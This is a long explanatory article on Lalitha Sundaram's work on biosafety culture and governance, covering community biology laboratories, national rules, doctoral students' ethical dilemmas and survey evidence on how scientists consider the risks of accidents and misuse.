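# Lalitha Sundaram on the Culture of Biorisk Management in Laboratories and Institutions

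## Sundaram's work and the meaning of biorisk management culture

Lalitha Sundaram researches biological security at the University of Cambridge. She argues that governing a science means more than regulating it. She uses "governance" to mean how technologies are "shaped and steered". Research culture, meaning the norms and habits that scientists learn from their training and from each other, is in her view a central part of governance.

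Sundaram's book chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) starts from the observation that people do science, so it matters who they are, how they trained and what responsibility they feel towards the world. She writes that treating governance as only laws reduces it to allowing or blocking work, and overlooks the many other influences on a scientist's choices.

If norms count as governance, culture is part of governance by definition. But the claims that culture changes what people do in the lab, and that institutions can change culture on purpose, need evidence. Sundaram herself describes research culture as very difficult to study and to change.

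### Basic terms

Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to, or release of, biological agents such as bacteria, viruses and toxins, for example by wearing gloves. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, materials and knowledge, for example by locking freezers. The two can conflict. A sign on a laboratory door that names the pathogen inside warns cleaners of the hazard, but it also helps a thief find the pathogen.

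Biorisk management is the combined practice of biosafety and biosecurity in a laboratory or institution. Its aim, in the words of Future Africa's *One Health Focus*, is to study biological risks "without the work itself becoming a source of harm".

Laboratories are classified by containment into four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 (lowest) to BSL-4 (highest). The requirements at BSL-1 are modest. European law on genetically modified microorganisms has a similar scale. Its Containment Level 1 requires an on-site autoclave (a steam steriliser), suitable protective clothing, and an easily cleaned work surface that resists water, acids and disinfectants, according to Sundaram, Ajioka and Molloy (2023) in *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe*. Scientists at BSL-4, who handle agents such as Ebola virus, work in air-supplied suits or at sealed cabinets.

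A biosafety level describes a room, its equipment and a set of procedures, but these alone don't make the room safe. *Laboratory biosafety in India*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists four conditions for safe operation. Reliable containment is the only one an institution can buy and install. The others are well-trained staff, knowledgeable supervisors and adherence to manuals and standard practices.

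Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. A study of the mutations that let an animal virus spread between mammals may help both vaccine developers and a person who wants such a virus. Good containment does not solve this problem, because researchers publish the results in journals.

Catastrophic biological risk is the risk that a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event will do severe harm on a global scale. Researchers have no agreed definition of a global catastrophic risk, according to *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda that Sundaram co-wrote. Most definitions refer to deaths in the millions or billions, and COVID-19 either falls short or only just qualifies, depending on the definition.

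### Culture and compliance

Compliance means meeting the requirements set by law, a funder or an institution. Safety culture means the shared beliefs, habits and expectations that shape how people handle risk, including when nobody is checking. The two usually produce the same behaviour, so the difference is easiest to see when the paperwork is in order but the equipment is faulty.

Suppose a researcher works at BSL-2 with a bacterium that causes disease in people. She uses a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated and partly enclosed workbench. A fan draws air inwards through the front opening, which keeps infectious droplets away from her face, and a filter cleans the air before it leaves. The cabinet passed an engineer's test in March, and the dated certificate is on the front. In June she notices that a strip of tissue taped to the opening, which normally flutters inwards, is hanging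 limp.

The institution had the cabinet tested at the required intervals, and an auditor who came that afternoon would find a valid certificate. The required training record and written risk assessment are also on file. Many safety rules oblige staff to report faults they know about, so carrying on might well be a breach. But nobody else saw the tissue, so compliance depends on her willingness to report the fault.

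In a laboratory with a good safety culture, she stops, seals her samples, puts a notice on the cabinet and tells the laboratory manager, even though she will lose an experiment that is three days in. She expects no blame, because she has seen colleagues do the same without being blamed. Her principal investigator, the senior scientist who leads the group, accepts the delay. Someone finds out who else has used the cabinet since March and whether they need medical advice. The safety office asks whether the inspection missed the fault or the fault developed later. In a laboratory with a poor culture, she remembers how the group treated the last person who held up the work, and the certificate gives her a reason to carry on.

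Inspection still matters, even where people are conscientious, because it finds faults they cannot see. A strip of tissue will show that a fan has failed, but finding a small leak in the filter takes an instrument. In a good culture, people deal with the faults that turn up between inspections.

Most lapses are more mundane than a broken cabinet. Krishnamurthy's *Integrating Biosafety Culture*, an article for laboratory managers, describes staff rushing to finish in a BSL-2 tissue-culture room. They leave a work surface without decontaminating it, or drop a pipette tip into the wrong waste, and a colleague questions them. Written procedures already forbid both shortcuts, but culture leads colleagues to speak up about them and makes doing so normal in the group.

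Culture also matters where a uniform rule would fit badly. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* gives the example of foot-and-mouth disease, which needs stricter laboratory containment in Britain, where an outbreak would severely damage trade, than in a country where the disease already circulates. Chatham House wants laboratories to move away from one-size-fits-all standards and build a risk-based approach into their culture. This is harder for staff than following a list because they have to judge the risk themselves, and poorly trained staff may judge it badly.

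The idea of a biorisk management culture predates Sundaram's work. Contributors to the *Culture Training Catalogue* (2019) from ABSA, the American biosafety association, included Emory University, the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Genspace and BUGSS, two American community laboratories (shared, member-run spaces for biology outside the usual institutions). Sundaram's contribution is to treat culture as a part of governance that policymakers should study and use. In her article *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), she asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and then "does regulatory oversight necessarily lead to safer practice?" The limp strip of tissue is one reason to think it does not.

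### From the laboratory to policy

Sundaram trained as a laboratory biologist. For her Cambridge doctorate, she studied how infection with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a disease-causing parasite, changes host cells' metabolism and their microRNAs, short molecules that help control which genes are active. A CV published by European Forum Alpbach dates the doctorate to 2017 and lists her as a senior laboratory technician in Cambridge's pathology department from 2012 to 2014. She has therefore worked in laboratories as both a technician and a scientist, which is useful background for writing about who in a laboratory can safely raise a concern.

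From 2014 to 2016 she worked on the Arsenic Biosensor Collaboration, a project to detect arsenic in Nepalese well water with engineered bacteria sealed inside a plastic device. Her job was to work out how to get the device from the laboratory into the field. This involved regulation in several countries and responsible research and innovation, an approach in which researchers consult the people their work will affect and examine its purposes and consequences while they can still change it. The project ended without approval for field use and later became a main case in a paper she co-wrote on European regulation.

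After a fellowship at King's College London on biotechnology and global health, she joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2017. CSER researches threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. She studied biological risk there and how to govern it.

In September 2023 Sundaram joined the new UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, whose members advise ministers on the safe use of engineered biology. Engineering Biology in Cambridge reported that the council's first task was to support work on the governance of DNA-based technology. The next month she began a part-time secondment to the Foreign Office's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit, as one of 44 academics placed across government.

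The secondment is now over. According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), she still sits on the advisory body, which has become the UK Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, and is an Assistant Research Professor at both CSER and the university's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. She has spent years helping governments write and interpret formal rules, and is hardly an opponent of them.

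### The publications and their evidence

Three texts carry most of the argument, and they offer different kinds of support.

The 2021 article, in the peer-reviewed journal *EMBO Reports*, is the one closest to fieldwork. It draws on Sundaram's interviews with people who practise DIY biology, biological experiments done outside universities, companies and research institutes. In the abstract, Sundaram urges policymakers to treat these laboratories as legitimate parts of science and to pay attention to their norms. Interviews are a good way to learn how a laboratory is meant to run and why its founders set it up that way, but they are weaker evidence of what members do when unobserved. People who know that outsiders worry about them also have a reason to describe themselves as careful.

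In the 2023 chapter, Sundaram argues from history and from other researchers' work. She discusses the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA, then recent efforts by AI researchers to set norms for their own field, and then the DIY biology interviews. She then makes proposals on education, professional bodies and funding. She explains why each might work, but does not report a trial showing, for example, that a new course changed how students behaved in the laboratory.

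In their 2023 paper, Sundaram, James Ajioka and Jennifer Molloy examine how well European regulations fit five cases, including bacteria that dye textiles, the arsenic biosensor and insects engineered for sterility. Ajioka co-founded the dyeing company, he and Sundaram both worked on the biosensor, and Molloy did doctoral research with the insect company. These ties, which they disclose, give them detail that an outsider would struggle to get, but also mean that they are writing about delays to projects in which they or their collaborators had a stake. The paper contains little about safety culture itself, but it is relevant because researchers sometimes work where the rules are unclear, and Sundaram and colleagues argue that they must then consider more than what is legal.

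Sundaram has also contributed to a larger body of collective work. CSER's list includes a 2020 horizon scan of bioengineering, a set of 80 questions for UK biological security and a submission of evidence for the UK's biosecurity strategy. Such exercises pool expert judgement about which issues deserve attention. Some have dozens of named contributors, so readers can't tell which judgements were Sundaram's.

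As of January 2025, CSER's list contained no study of safety culture in the institutional laboratories where most professional biology happens. A search of PubMed, preprint servers, news and the wider web for 2024 to 2026 also found none, though it was not exhaustive. The COVID-19 research agenda was revised in January 2024, but it is about how governments handle pandemics.

In the 2023 chapter, Sundaram remarks that pathogen research seems to have produced little work on wider ethical or social questions beyond adherence to legal biosafety frameworks, and that people outside the field have usually raised the safety and security concerns. If she is right, this gap is serious, because the laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms are the ones whose culture most needs study. A direct test of whether culture affects safety would compare infections, spills and near misses across laboratories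 with similar equipment and different cultures. Her published case for culture does not rest on such a comparison.

### Current projects

CSaP lists three current projects: an evaluation of pandemic tabletop exercises, One Health biosecurity, and the intersection of biosecurity with artificial intelligence.

In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts talk through an imagined crisis as it develops. Alshallal reports in *Navigating future pandemics* that Sundaram and her collaborators were conducting a meta-analysis of more than 50 such exercises, which she described on 24 June 2025 at a panel on future pandemics during CSaP's annual conference. Early findings showed that organisers often choose human or zoonotic pandemics (zoonotic diseases pass from animals to people) and that scenarios tend to copy the last crisis. This may leave countries under-prepared for a new kind of threat. Sundaram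 called for more imaginative scenarios and better evaluation of what exercises achieve.

The finding fits what Rietveld and colleagues had already written about the years before COVID-19. Many countries had rehearsed for influenza. A Dutch exercise in 2019 dealt mainly with communication and coordination, and left little room for the kind of hard choices officials faced a few months later. The British government had run exercises on coronaviruses but still based its early response on influenza scenarios, which suggests that imagining the right scenario is only part of the problem. Better evaluation might help if it tracks what happens to the lessons after an exercise ends. No paper from the tabletop project has turned up so far, so its results are known only from a conference talk.

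One Health starts from the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is connected. In that setting, "biosecurity" often has a broader meaning, which can include keeping diseases off farms and invasive species out of a country. In *One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health*, Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues (2025) find that One Health and biosecurity share the aim of protecting people, animals and ecosystems from biological hazards but work largely separately.

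Engineering Biology in Cambridge lists the convergence of AI and biotechnology among Sundaram's research interests. Proposals in this area borrow from laboratory practice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that researchers assess risks and safeguards before a project begins and review them throughout. It also describes a plan for "Biosecurity Data Levels", which would put tighter controls on biological datasets that are easier to misuse with AI.

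Sundaram's present post is part of a wider Cambridge effort on engineered pandemics. On the 2025 panel she used the term broadly, for pandemics that human actions make worse, deliberately or by accident, and gave the emergence of HIV in colonial Kinshasa as an example. The university's Engineered Pandemics Risk Management Programme began in 2024 with a donation of £5.25 million. University of Cambridge's *Far-sighted donation enables new initiative to address engineered pandemics* defines the programme's scope to include natural and artificial pathogens released by accident or malice.

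The programme has four strands: the people who might cause such a pandemic, the biology of the pathogens, modelling, and policy. Research governance falls under the first, where the team wants a framework that manages risk in infectious disease research while leaving scientists free to pursue it. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Clare Bryant, a Cambridge immunologist who later spoke on the same panel as Sundaram, said that scientists are largely responsible for policing their own work, and that rapid progress in genomics and AI is making self-regulation harder to manage.

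## How community laboratories control risk

Sundaram's main evidence that scientists can police their own work comes from people outside professional science who work in community laboratories. These laboratories rely heavily on self-governance, which means the norms, codes and controls that a scientific community sets and applies to itself. They do so because they usually have no safety office or ethics committee above them and get little of the grant money that comes with conditions.

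### What Sundaram asked and found

*Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* begins with the problem that DIY biology goes by many names. People call it garage biotechnology, biohacking, citizen science, "bio-punk" or even transhumanism, and some treat it as synonymous with synthetic biology. Each name suggests different people and activities. A rule aimed at people who experiment on their own bodies would do little to reduce risk in a shared laboratory where members put new genes into harmless bacteria.

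Sundaram asked how DIY spaces fit into existing law, how they practise biosafety, and how norms affect what they do. In the 2023 chapter, she writes that all DIY laboratories fall under their country's biosafety and biosecurity rules, so "unregulated" is the wrong word for them, but they lack the extra oversight that a university adds. She found codes of ethics, house rules and working practices in its place, which founders had often designed to "promote a culture of trust, accountability and responsibility". She accepts that some DIY biologists work entirely alone and attract the most attention, but thinks they give a misleading picture of the field.

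Sundaram therefore advises policymakers to take the laboratories' norms seriously. A regulator who assumes that a laboratory has no controls may duplicate the ones that work, or interfere with them.

Sundaram's interviews show that an activity without university-style oversight can still have safeguards. Her summary in the chapter does not say how many people she interviewed or in which countries, so it's hard to know how common each control is. The interviews also don't establish how well the safeguards work or whether oversight makes practice safer, which is her other question. Answering that question would require comparing laboratories under stricter and looser rules.

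### A new member's path through the controls

A hypothetical software developer wants to join a community laboratory and make bacteria glow. Laboratories differ, so her path combines the controls Sundaram describes with examples from particular American laboratories.

A community laboratory interviews an applicant before giving her a key. Genspace, in New York, vets every new member and project for safety, according to *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, a submission to the UK government by Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues. An interviewer can spot an applicant who is vague about her plans, objects to the rules or wants to do something the laboratory can't handle. A convincing liar will probably get through, and so will an honest person whose plans change later. Someone the laboratory turns away can still buy equipment online and work at home.

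Next she agrees to a code of ethics, which many of the laboratories require for membership. DIY biologists drafted the movement's codes at workshops in Europe and the United States in 2011. The text on biosafety is four words long, "Safety: adopt safe practices", as Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) note in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*. She can't learn from it whether her experiment is allowed, but it gives the laboratory grounds to expel her if she is reckless.

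House rules are more useful. BioCurious, in California, has required members to submit every protocol to its safety group and to declare all reagents before bringing them in. It bans human samples and injections, and genetically modified material must stay in the laboratory where members made it. Members may work only at BSL-1 unless BioCurious specifically says otherwise. Most community laboratories keep to BSL-1, according to the legal study *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, but at least one, in Berkeley, allows BSL-2 work. Such rules keep well-meaning members from breaking safety practices out of ignorance, but they won't stop someone who signs without reading them or leaves with a tube in her pocket.

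Community laboratories also use safety training to control risk. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, BioCurious required it of everyone who used its wet laboratory, whatever their education or experience. This is sensible, since even an experienced scientist may not know where a particular laboratory keeps its spill kit. But an induction can't replace months of working beside an experienced colleague. In *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), a British organiser says that universities teach laboratory work as a kind of apprenticeship, which is hard to copy outside a formal setting. Community laboratories mostly run group workshops instead, and have too few qualified volunteers to meet demand.

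Her project also needs approval. At BioCurious, a safety committee reviewed requests to use organisms that were not on an approved list, and could accept, change or reject the experiment. A committee can catch a bad plan, but it relies on what the member tells it, and she may not know what her materials contain. Zulkefli and colleagues cite a 2017 European warning about DIY CRISPR gene-editing kits that contained disease-causing bacteria resistant to several drugs. A member using such a kit for an approved BSL-1 experiment could have followed every instruction and still grown a pathogen.

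A member works at the bench with a partner or in a group, which Sundaram says encourages openness and discussion. A partner may notice an unlabelled dish or realise that the experiment is not the one the committee approved. But two beginners can easily make the same mistake, and friends may overlook each other's lapses. The rule also depends on having enough people, and British organisers told Eireiner that membership fell dramatically during the pandemic.

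Finally, a member needs someone to tell when a dish grows something unexpected. Sundaram found many lines of communication between members and the people who manage safety. These can reveal doubts and near misses that an inspector would never hear about, as long as members speak up and somebody answers. Volunteers with day jobs run many of the laboratories, and they don't always answer. Eireiner found dozens of public posts from newcomers that had no replies, and British regulators reported that their own messages also went unanswered. Organisers call unresponsive laboratories "zombie spaces". The unanswered posts were typically about meetings, projects and inductions, not accidents, but these laboratories probably wouldn't respond promptly to a spill either.

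### Reputation and the handbook

Sundaram argues that volunteers go to this trouble partly because they help to run the laboratory, which makes them more alert to safety and to the damage a scandal would do. They have a strong incentive to behave responsibly and "to be seen to be doing so".

Later interviews confirm the concern with reputation. One person told Wexler and colleagues that the press "loves a story about people acting dangerously" and that such stories hurt everyone in the field. Canadian DIY biologists were keen to distance themselves from Josiah Zayner, an American biohacker known for experimenting on himself in public.

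A laboratory that wants to look safe usually has to behave safely. But after an accident that nobody outside has noticed, concern for its reputation gives it a reason to keep quiet. Reputation also does less to restrain a person working alone, who has no laboratory to embarrass and may even want the publicity.

The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, released in October 2020, gives laboratories about 250 pages of more concrete guidance. Its writers include laboratory leaders, policy experts and the president of ABSA. They cover biological, chemical and equipment safety, as well as problems that a university manual would probably leave out, such as how to interview applicants, work with children at festivals and build a laboratory in an unusual space. An outside grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, paid for a three-day biosafety "boot camp" in 2019 and for efforts to assess laboratories' procedures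 and develop best practice.

With the handbook, a new laboratory no longer has to write its own rules or copy them from a university with a much larger budget. A laboratory can have the handbook without using it, but events in 2020 gave some idea of how much DIY biologists use written guidance.

### A test during COVID-19

In early 2020, thousands of people joined Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, to work on tests, treatments and protective equipment for COVID-19. Anyone could propose a project. On 11 March, JOGL's chief executive suggested a biosafety board, and by early April the board's ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines.

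Wexler and colleagues searched JOGL's public messages from March to August 2020 and analysed about 1,300 pages of material. They then interviewed 31 people: 13 who had worked on or discussed biosafety, 12 from projects and 6 from JOGL's leadership. The messages are a valuable addition to the interviews because they show what people wrote to each other at the time, though the researchers could not see private messages.

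Some of the findings fit Sundaram's account well. When people talked about swabbing surfaces, which could have brought the virus into their laboratories, others quickly warned of the danger. The board formed fast because most members already knew each other from earlier biosafety work, and they could borrow from the unpublished handbook.

But the board had little power. Most members wanted to advise projects, not approve or ban them. Some thought compulsory review would drive people away, and others pointed out that they had no procedure for enforcing decisions. They also worried about liability if a project they had approved hurt someone. JOGL's leaders kept the power to exclude people, but the code of conduct covered harassment and trolling, not unsafe experiments, and breaking the advisory guidelines was not grounds for removal.

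In late 2020, RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and taking its own COVID-19 vaccine, showed interest in joining JOGL. The board was no longer active, so nobody carried out a formal review. JOGL's leaders and two board members held an informal call with the group, after which its members went quiet on the platform. One person recalled that JOGL had "shut down" RaDVaC, while another said it had not kicked the group out. Two interviewees credited the limits set by the guidelines. If they are right, those limits still held after the board that wrote them had stopped meeting. But the vaccine instructions were already public, and Wexler and colleagues warn that groups shut out of the community may carry on in isolation.

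The guidelines had less visible effect on everyday work. Nine of the 12 project members knew about them, but none mentioned using them. Many had no reason to, because they were writing software or their projects never got far enough to raise a biosafety problem. Interviewees thought that the few advanced projects had experienced leaders who were already working safely.

Eight of the nine who knew about the guidelines had received a small grant from JOGL, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow them. None of the three who were unaware of the guidelines had a grant. The sample is tiny, but making agreement a condition of funding seems to have spread the norm better than goodwill did.

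### Canada, Britain and Germany

National rules differ a good deal, and comparing them helps somewhat with Sundaram's question about oversight. Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists (eight in Canada, seven in Britain and eight in Germany) between May 2020 and September 2022. A second paper, Eireiner (2025), *Envisioning grassroots science*, adds an online survey of 152 DIY biologists and interviews with five regulators, but it also uses the original interviews, so the two papers are not independent confirmation of each other.

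Canada relies most openly on self-regulation. One Canadian regulator described an approach that treats DIY biology as safe until proven otherwise. The Public Health Agency of Canada shares expertise and hosted national meetings in 2016 and 2020 to encourage what it calls a "culture of safety". Canadians talk freely about their garage laboratories. Community laboratories there must still meet the same regulatory requirements as academic and industrial ones, so self-regulation supplements the law.

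Canadian interviewees praised this arrangement, saying that members watch over each other and that their laboratories can't do much that is dangerous. One thought community laboratories were too small for the stupid mistakes and illegal acts that happen at universities. That is not very reassuring, since a small group also has fewer people to notice a mistake. A few interviewees worried about visitors who don't know the precautions.

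Germany allows genetic engineering only on approved premises. Anyone who does it elsewhere risks a fine of up to €50,000 or up to three years in prison, according to Zulkefli and colleagues. Most of the Germans Eireiner interviewed accepted the strict rules, and many said their projects did not need genetic modification anyway. They often listed what could go wrong in a DIY laboratory and explained how to prevent it. Strict law and a careful culture can evidently coexist, but the interviews can't establish whether one produced the other.

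The German rules also have a drawback. An organiser said that opening a laboratory soon brings many requirements that groups can't afford to meet, and that a lot of activity happens at home. Much of this may be harmless, such as growing mushrooms, but people working at home have no partner or safety lead with them. Several interviewees did not know which authority to contact.

Britain also confines genetic modification to registered premises, and in 2022 only two community laboratories, in Cambridge and London, were registered. Organisers there liked the official guidance, but most of those interviewed had never heard from a regulator. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees DIY biology in Britain, has only sporadic contact with the groups and gathers intelligence about possible risks.

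The comparison rests on what people said, not on counts of infections or spills, so it can't establish which country is safest. It does suggest that regulators can lose track of people in different ways. Canada's meetings build trust with the people who attend them. Germany's rules keep genetic engineering in properly equipped rooms, but the expense may discourage shared laboratories, where colleagues can see each other's work.

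Zulkefli and colleagues want governments to go further and license DIY biologists, with compulsory training in biosafety, ethics and risk assessment and a register of people and projects. One of the two lead contacts for their submission worked at CSER, Sundaram's own research centre, so the centre's researchers differ in emphasis. Zulkefli's group argues that existing codes are too vague, that people judge their own work too kindly, and that few may comply without oversight or penalties. The group also proposes stronger self-regulation, because licences alone would not create good habits. But earlier research cited by Wexler and colleagues found DIY biologists especially opposed to mandatory, rule-based oversight, so some may not apply for a licence.

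### People whom the norms do not reach

Organised laboratories are much easier to study than people working alone because they have websites, hold events and sometimes answer researchers' emails. Eireiner recruited participants through events, laboratories and personal referrals, and acknowledges that people with home laboratories may be under-represented. Sundaram's account of screening and partnered work likewise applies only to people who have joined a laboratory.

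Defenders of DIY biology reply that few people work alone. According to The Conversation's *From coronavirus tests to open source insulin and beyond*, research shows that 92% of biohackers work in community laboratories. This figure is uncertain, because solitary workers are the hardest to count. Even if it is right, the other 8% could be a fair number of people. The DIYbio Google Group had more than 5,100 members in 2022, and 8% of them would be about 400, though not everyone on a mailing list does experiments.

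A better reply is that biology is hard to do alone. Canadian interviewees said that newcomers need help from the community to succeed, which brings them into contact with its norms. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* makes a similar point about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions. Amateurs have struggled with even rudimentary experiments because they lack it, and the members who attempt sophisticated work tend to be trained biologists. However, trained biologists depend less on a community laboratory because they have the skill to work alone.

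Cheaper and easier tools weaken the argument further. Consumers can now get DNA synthesis and CRISPR kits, according to the essay *DIY biology a risk in the making*, while the usual safety frameworks assume a formal laboratory. Amino Labs, a Canadian company, sells beginners' kits and promises that the kit can be the mentor. That may help a school with no biologist on hand, but a kit can't replace a mentor in interviewing users or noticing when they start doing something else.

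The lack of incident data makes this hard to settle. A laboratory that reports no accidents may be careful or lucky, or it may not be reporting the accidents it has, and home experimenters have even less reason to report. A confidential system for reporting spills and near misses would help, particularly if it were open to people who don't belong to a laboratory. It would also be worth following members after they leave, because someone who has learned to grow bacteria in a community laboratory can go on to do it at home, where it matters a great deal whether she keeps the safe habits she learned.

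## How training, supervisors and professional bodies shape conduct

In her 2023 chapter, Sundaram asks how university scientists come to feel responsible for what their research might lead to, and what stops them from acting on that feeling. Unlike the founders of a community laboratory, who can choose its members and write its rules, these scientists usually join a group that already has its own habits, under a supervisor who controls the work.

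### How scientists learn responsibility

Sundaram points out that new people enter a field every year, so teaching them is an obvious way to change its culture. Many of them now learn a narrow idea of risk. They work within one discipline, under the everyday pressures of academia or industry, and may think only about how an experiment could harm them and their labmates. Unless their subject has a history like that of atomic science, they may never have heard of existential risk.

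Fields differ in how much they discuss ethics. Medicine has a long tradition of written moral guidance, such as the Hippocratic Oath. Computer ethics dates from the 1940s, but developers have only recently begun to take it seriously, after public anger over privacy and the sale of data. Sundaram sees little ethical discussion in pathogen research beyond legal biosafety duties. A scientist there may become very good at risk assessments without ever discussing whether an experiment is worth doing. This is her impression, and she has not surveyed the field.

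Sundaram proposes mandatory teaching on existential risk, adapted to each discipline, because an optional course would mainly attract students who already care. Engineering degrees have long included ethics, and some synthetic biology courses now cover the science's effects on society, so the new material could be added to existing teaching. She expects students to welcome it because many have joined climate strikes and other campaigns.

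### A doctoral student's doubt

Teaching may not help much once a student starts research. A principal investigator (PI) in a veterinary virology group might, for example, ask a second-year doctoral student to find out how a livestock virus escapes the antibodies that a vaccine produces. The results could lead to a better vaccine, but the student worries that they would also help someone start an outbreak that the present vaccine can't stop. The virus doesn't infect people, the containment is adequate, the university's biosafety committee has approved the work and nobody has broken a rule.

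Her PI knows the field far better than she does and may have a good answer, for example that similar results are already public. But asking is risky for her. Sundaram notes that a student in the natural sciences depends on the PI for money, materials, equipment and intellectual direction, much more than a philosophy student would. She will also need a reference. The PI also faces pressures, including funding and career progression, and if the grant promises this experiment, objecting to it threatens the grant.

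She might raise the matter once, get a brief answer and drop it. The head of department may be a friend of the PI, and the biosafety office has already checked the containment. If she leaves the group, she could lose two years of work. She learned to notice the problem in her ethics module, but the module gave her no power to act on it. She will probably do the experiment and keep her doubts to herself.

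Sundaram wants doctoral training to teach students how to handle ethical grey areas without damaging their careers. She also wants commitment from institutions as well as individual PIs. If universities treat ethics as a core part of scientific education, she writes, "individual recalcitrant PIs can be circumvented".

Sundaram doesn't set out a procedure, but we can imagine one. The university could name someone outside the group to hear the student's concern in confidence. A second supervisor could have the authority to move her to another project, with money set aside for her stipend. An independent reviewer could ask the PI whether a weakened strain would do, or whether the paper needs every detail. The project might still go ahead unchanged, and that might be the right decision, but the student would have an answer from someone who doesn't need the results.

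Even this would not protect her completely, because in a group of six the PI can probably guess who complained and will still be running the laboratory.

### Professional bodies, pledges and the Convention

New courses for students also don't reach PIs, who may have finished training decades ago. Sundaram wants professional bodies and learned societies to reach them. Many of these bodies have codes of ethics, but the codes mostly cover conduct within the discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination and the consent of research participants. She would add a responsibility to the wider world. She also wants the bodies to be open about any money they take from the arms and fossil fuel industries, since a society that depends on such sponsors is badly placed to advise its members on global risk.

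Sundaram also proposes collective pledges. She thinks that many senior scientists worry privately about existential risk but are uneasy about speaking up. Her example is the Science Oath for the Climate, from the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, whose signatories promise to act in their professional and personal lives and to speak out in public. If the student's PI had signed a similar pledge about the misuse of biology, she would at least have a way to begin the conversation.

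People often underestimate how many of their colleagues share their private views, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management*, a review of what makes life scientists manage risk without supervision, Greene, Palmer and Relman say that telling people the true figures can sometimes change what they do. They suggest trying this for dual-use research, but cite no test of it there. A pledge is also a weak signal, since signing takes little effort and the least interested scientists won't sign.

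Sundaram's last proposal in this area concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans such weapons. Scientists often think it has nothing to do with their daily work. She suggests that its implementation office ask institutions to nominate a varied group of scientists for the treaty's yearly Meeting of Experts, so that the same people from fields already known to be risky don't attend every time. Diplomats would hear from a wider range of working scientists. The effect on laboratories would be smaller, because few people can attend and their colleagues would learn only what the attendees chose to pass on.

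### How scientists measure up to their own standards

Sundaram's account suggests that scientists think about accidents more than misuse and that career pressures discourage them from doing more. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, tested similar ideas at a prestigious American university in January and February 2022. They invited 347 people from laboratories that directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They received 183 responses and excluded 56 for rushing or failing attention checks, which left 127.

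To keep the survey short, its designers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four branches. Three branches had the same questions about different risks: laboratory accidents (35 people), deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological agents (37) and the release of information that others could use to cause harm (33). The other 22 people answered different questions about information release, including what misused research might damage.

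In the three main branches, Greene and colleagues asked participants how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it. Most considered it less often than they said a typical scientist should.

| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
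| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Information release | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Among students, postdocs and staff, the most common answer was that they had never or almost never considered misuse or information release in their laboratory. Yet most participants agreed that considering each risk was unofficially their job, from 71% for accidents to 93% for information release. Only seven people thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks.

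While 70% of respondents had received training focused on accidents, only 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on information release. Most said their group's meetings never or almost never covered misuse or information release. This supports Sundaram's view that scientists learn a narrow idea of risk.

The survey fits less well with the picture of a concerned student and an indifferent PI, because faculty were more likely than their juniors to meet their own standard. Each branch had only six or seven faculty members, so the difference could be partly chance. But a PI may well think about misuse and never mention it, in which case students would learn nothing from the example.

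The timing of a concern also matters. Participants rated information risks as less burdensome to address when designing a study (2.39 on a five-point scale) than when writing it up (3.29). The virology student would do better to raise her concern before the experiment than after it, when her PI has results to publish.

The survey had a small sample from one university and relied on people's own reports. Nearly all respondents worked at enhanced BSL-2 or below. Only four worked at BSL-3 and none at BSL-4, so the survey is a poor guide to the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Frequency is also a crude measure, because thinking about risk when a new person or machine arrives may be more useful than thinking about it every month. Greene and colleagues suspect that the people who didn't respond were less engaged than those who did, which would mean that engagement is lower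 than the survey suggests.

### Skills, motivation and discussion

Better training would help only if scientists used it, and *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management* gives reasons to doubt that they would. In annual surveys at an American conference, almost half of both laboratory scientists and safety staff named competing priorities as a barrier to better safety. This was the most common answer, followed by apathy. Across three studies, between 25% and 38% of laboratory researchers said they had been in an accident they did not report.

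Most training does little about this because it teaches skills on the assumption that people want to use them. Someone can know how to report a spill and still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The main American biosafety manual describes safety culture largely as a product of procedures, information, training and competency checks. The University of Texas at Arlington's manual opens with a full page on the culture of safety, then mentions it only once more.

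Some teachers try to motivate scientists with stories of past disasters and near misses. The review identified no study of whether this changes what scientists believe or do. Sundaram's proposed modules could also fail to change conduct, since a student may agree that a global catastrophe would be terrible but see no connection to her own flask of harmless bacteria.

The review also notes that life scientists strongly prefer to manage dual-use risks themselves, but that many of their arguments against regulation apply equally to self-restraint. If misuse is very unlikely, or another group will publish the same result anyway, scientists have little reason to hold back voluntarily.

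The most encouraging evidence comes from training within research groups. UC Riverside's *Getting scientists to talk ethics* (2020) describes a trial that assigned 34 science and engineering laboratories either to training in discussing ethics or to a control group. Members of the trained laboratories reported better discussions, a better atmosphere and a greater understanding of how ethics related to their research.

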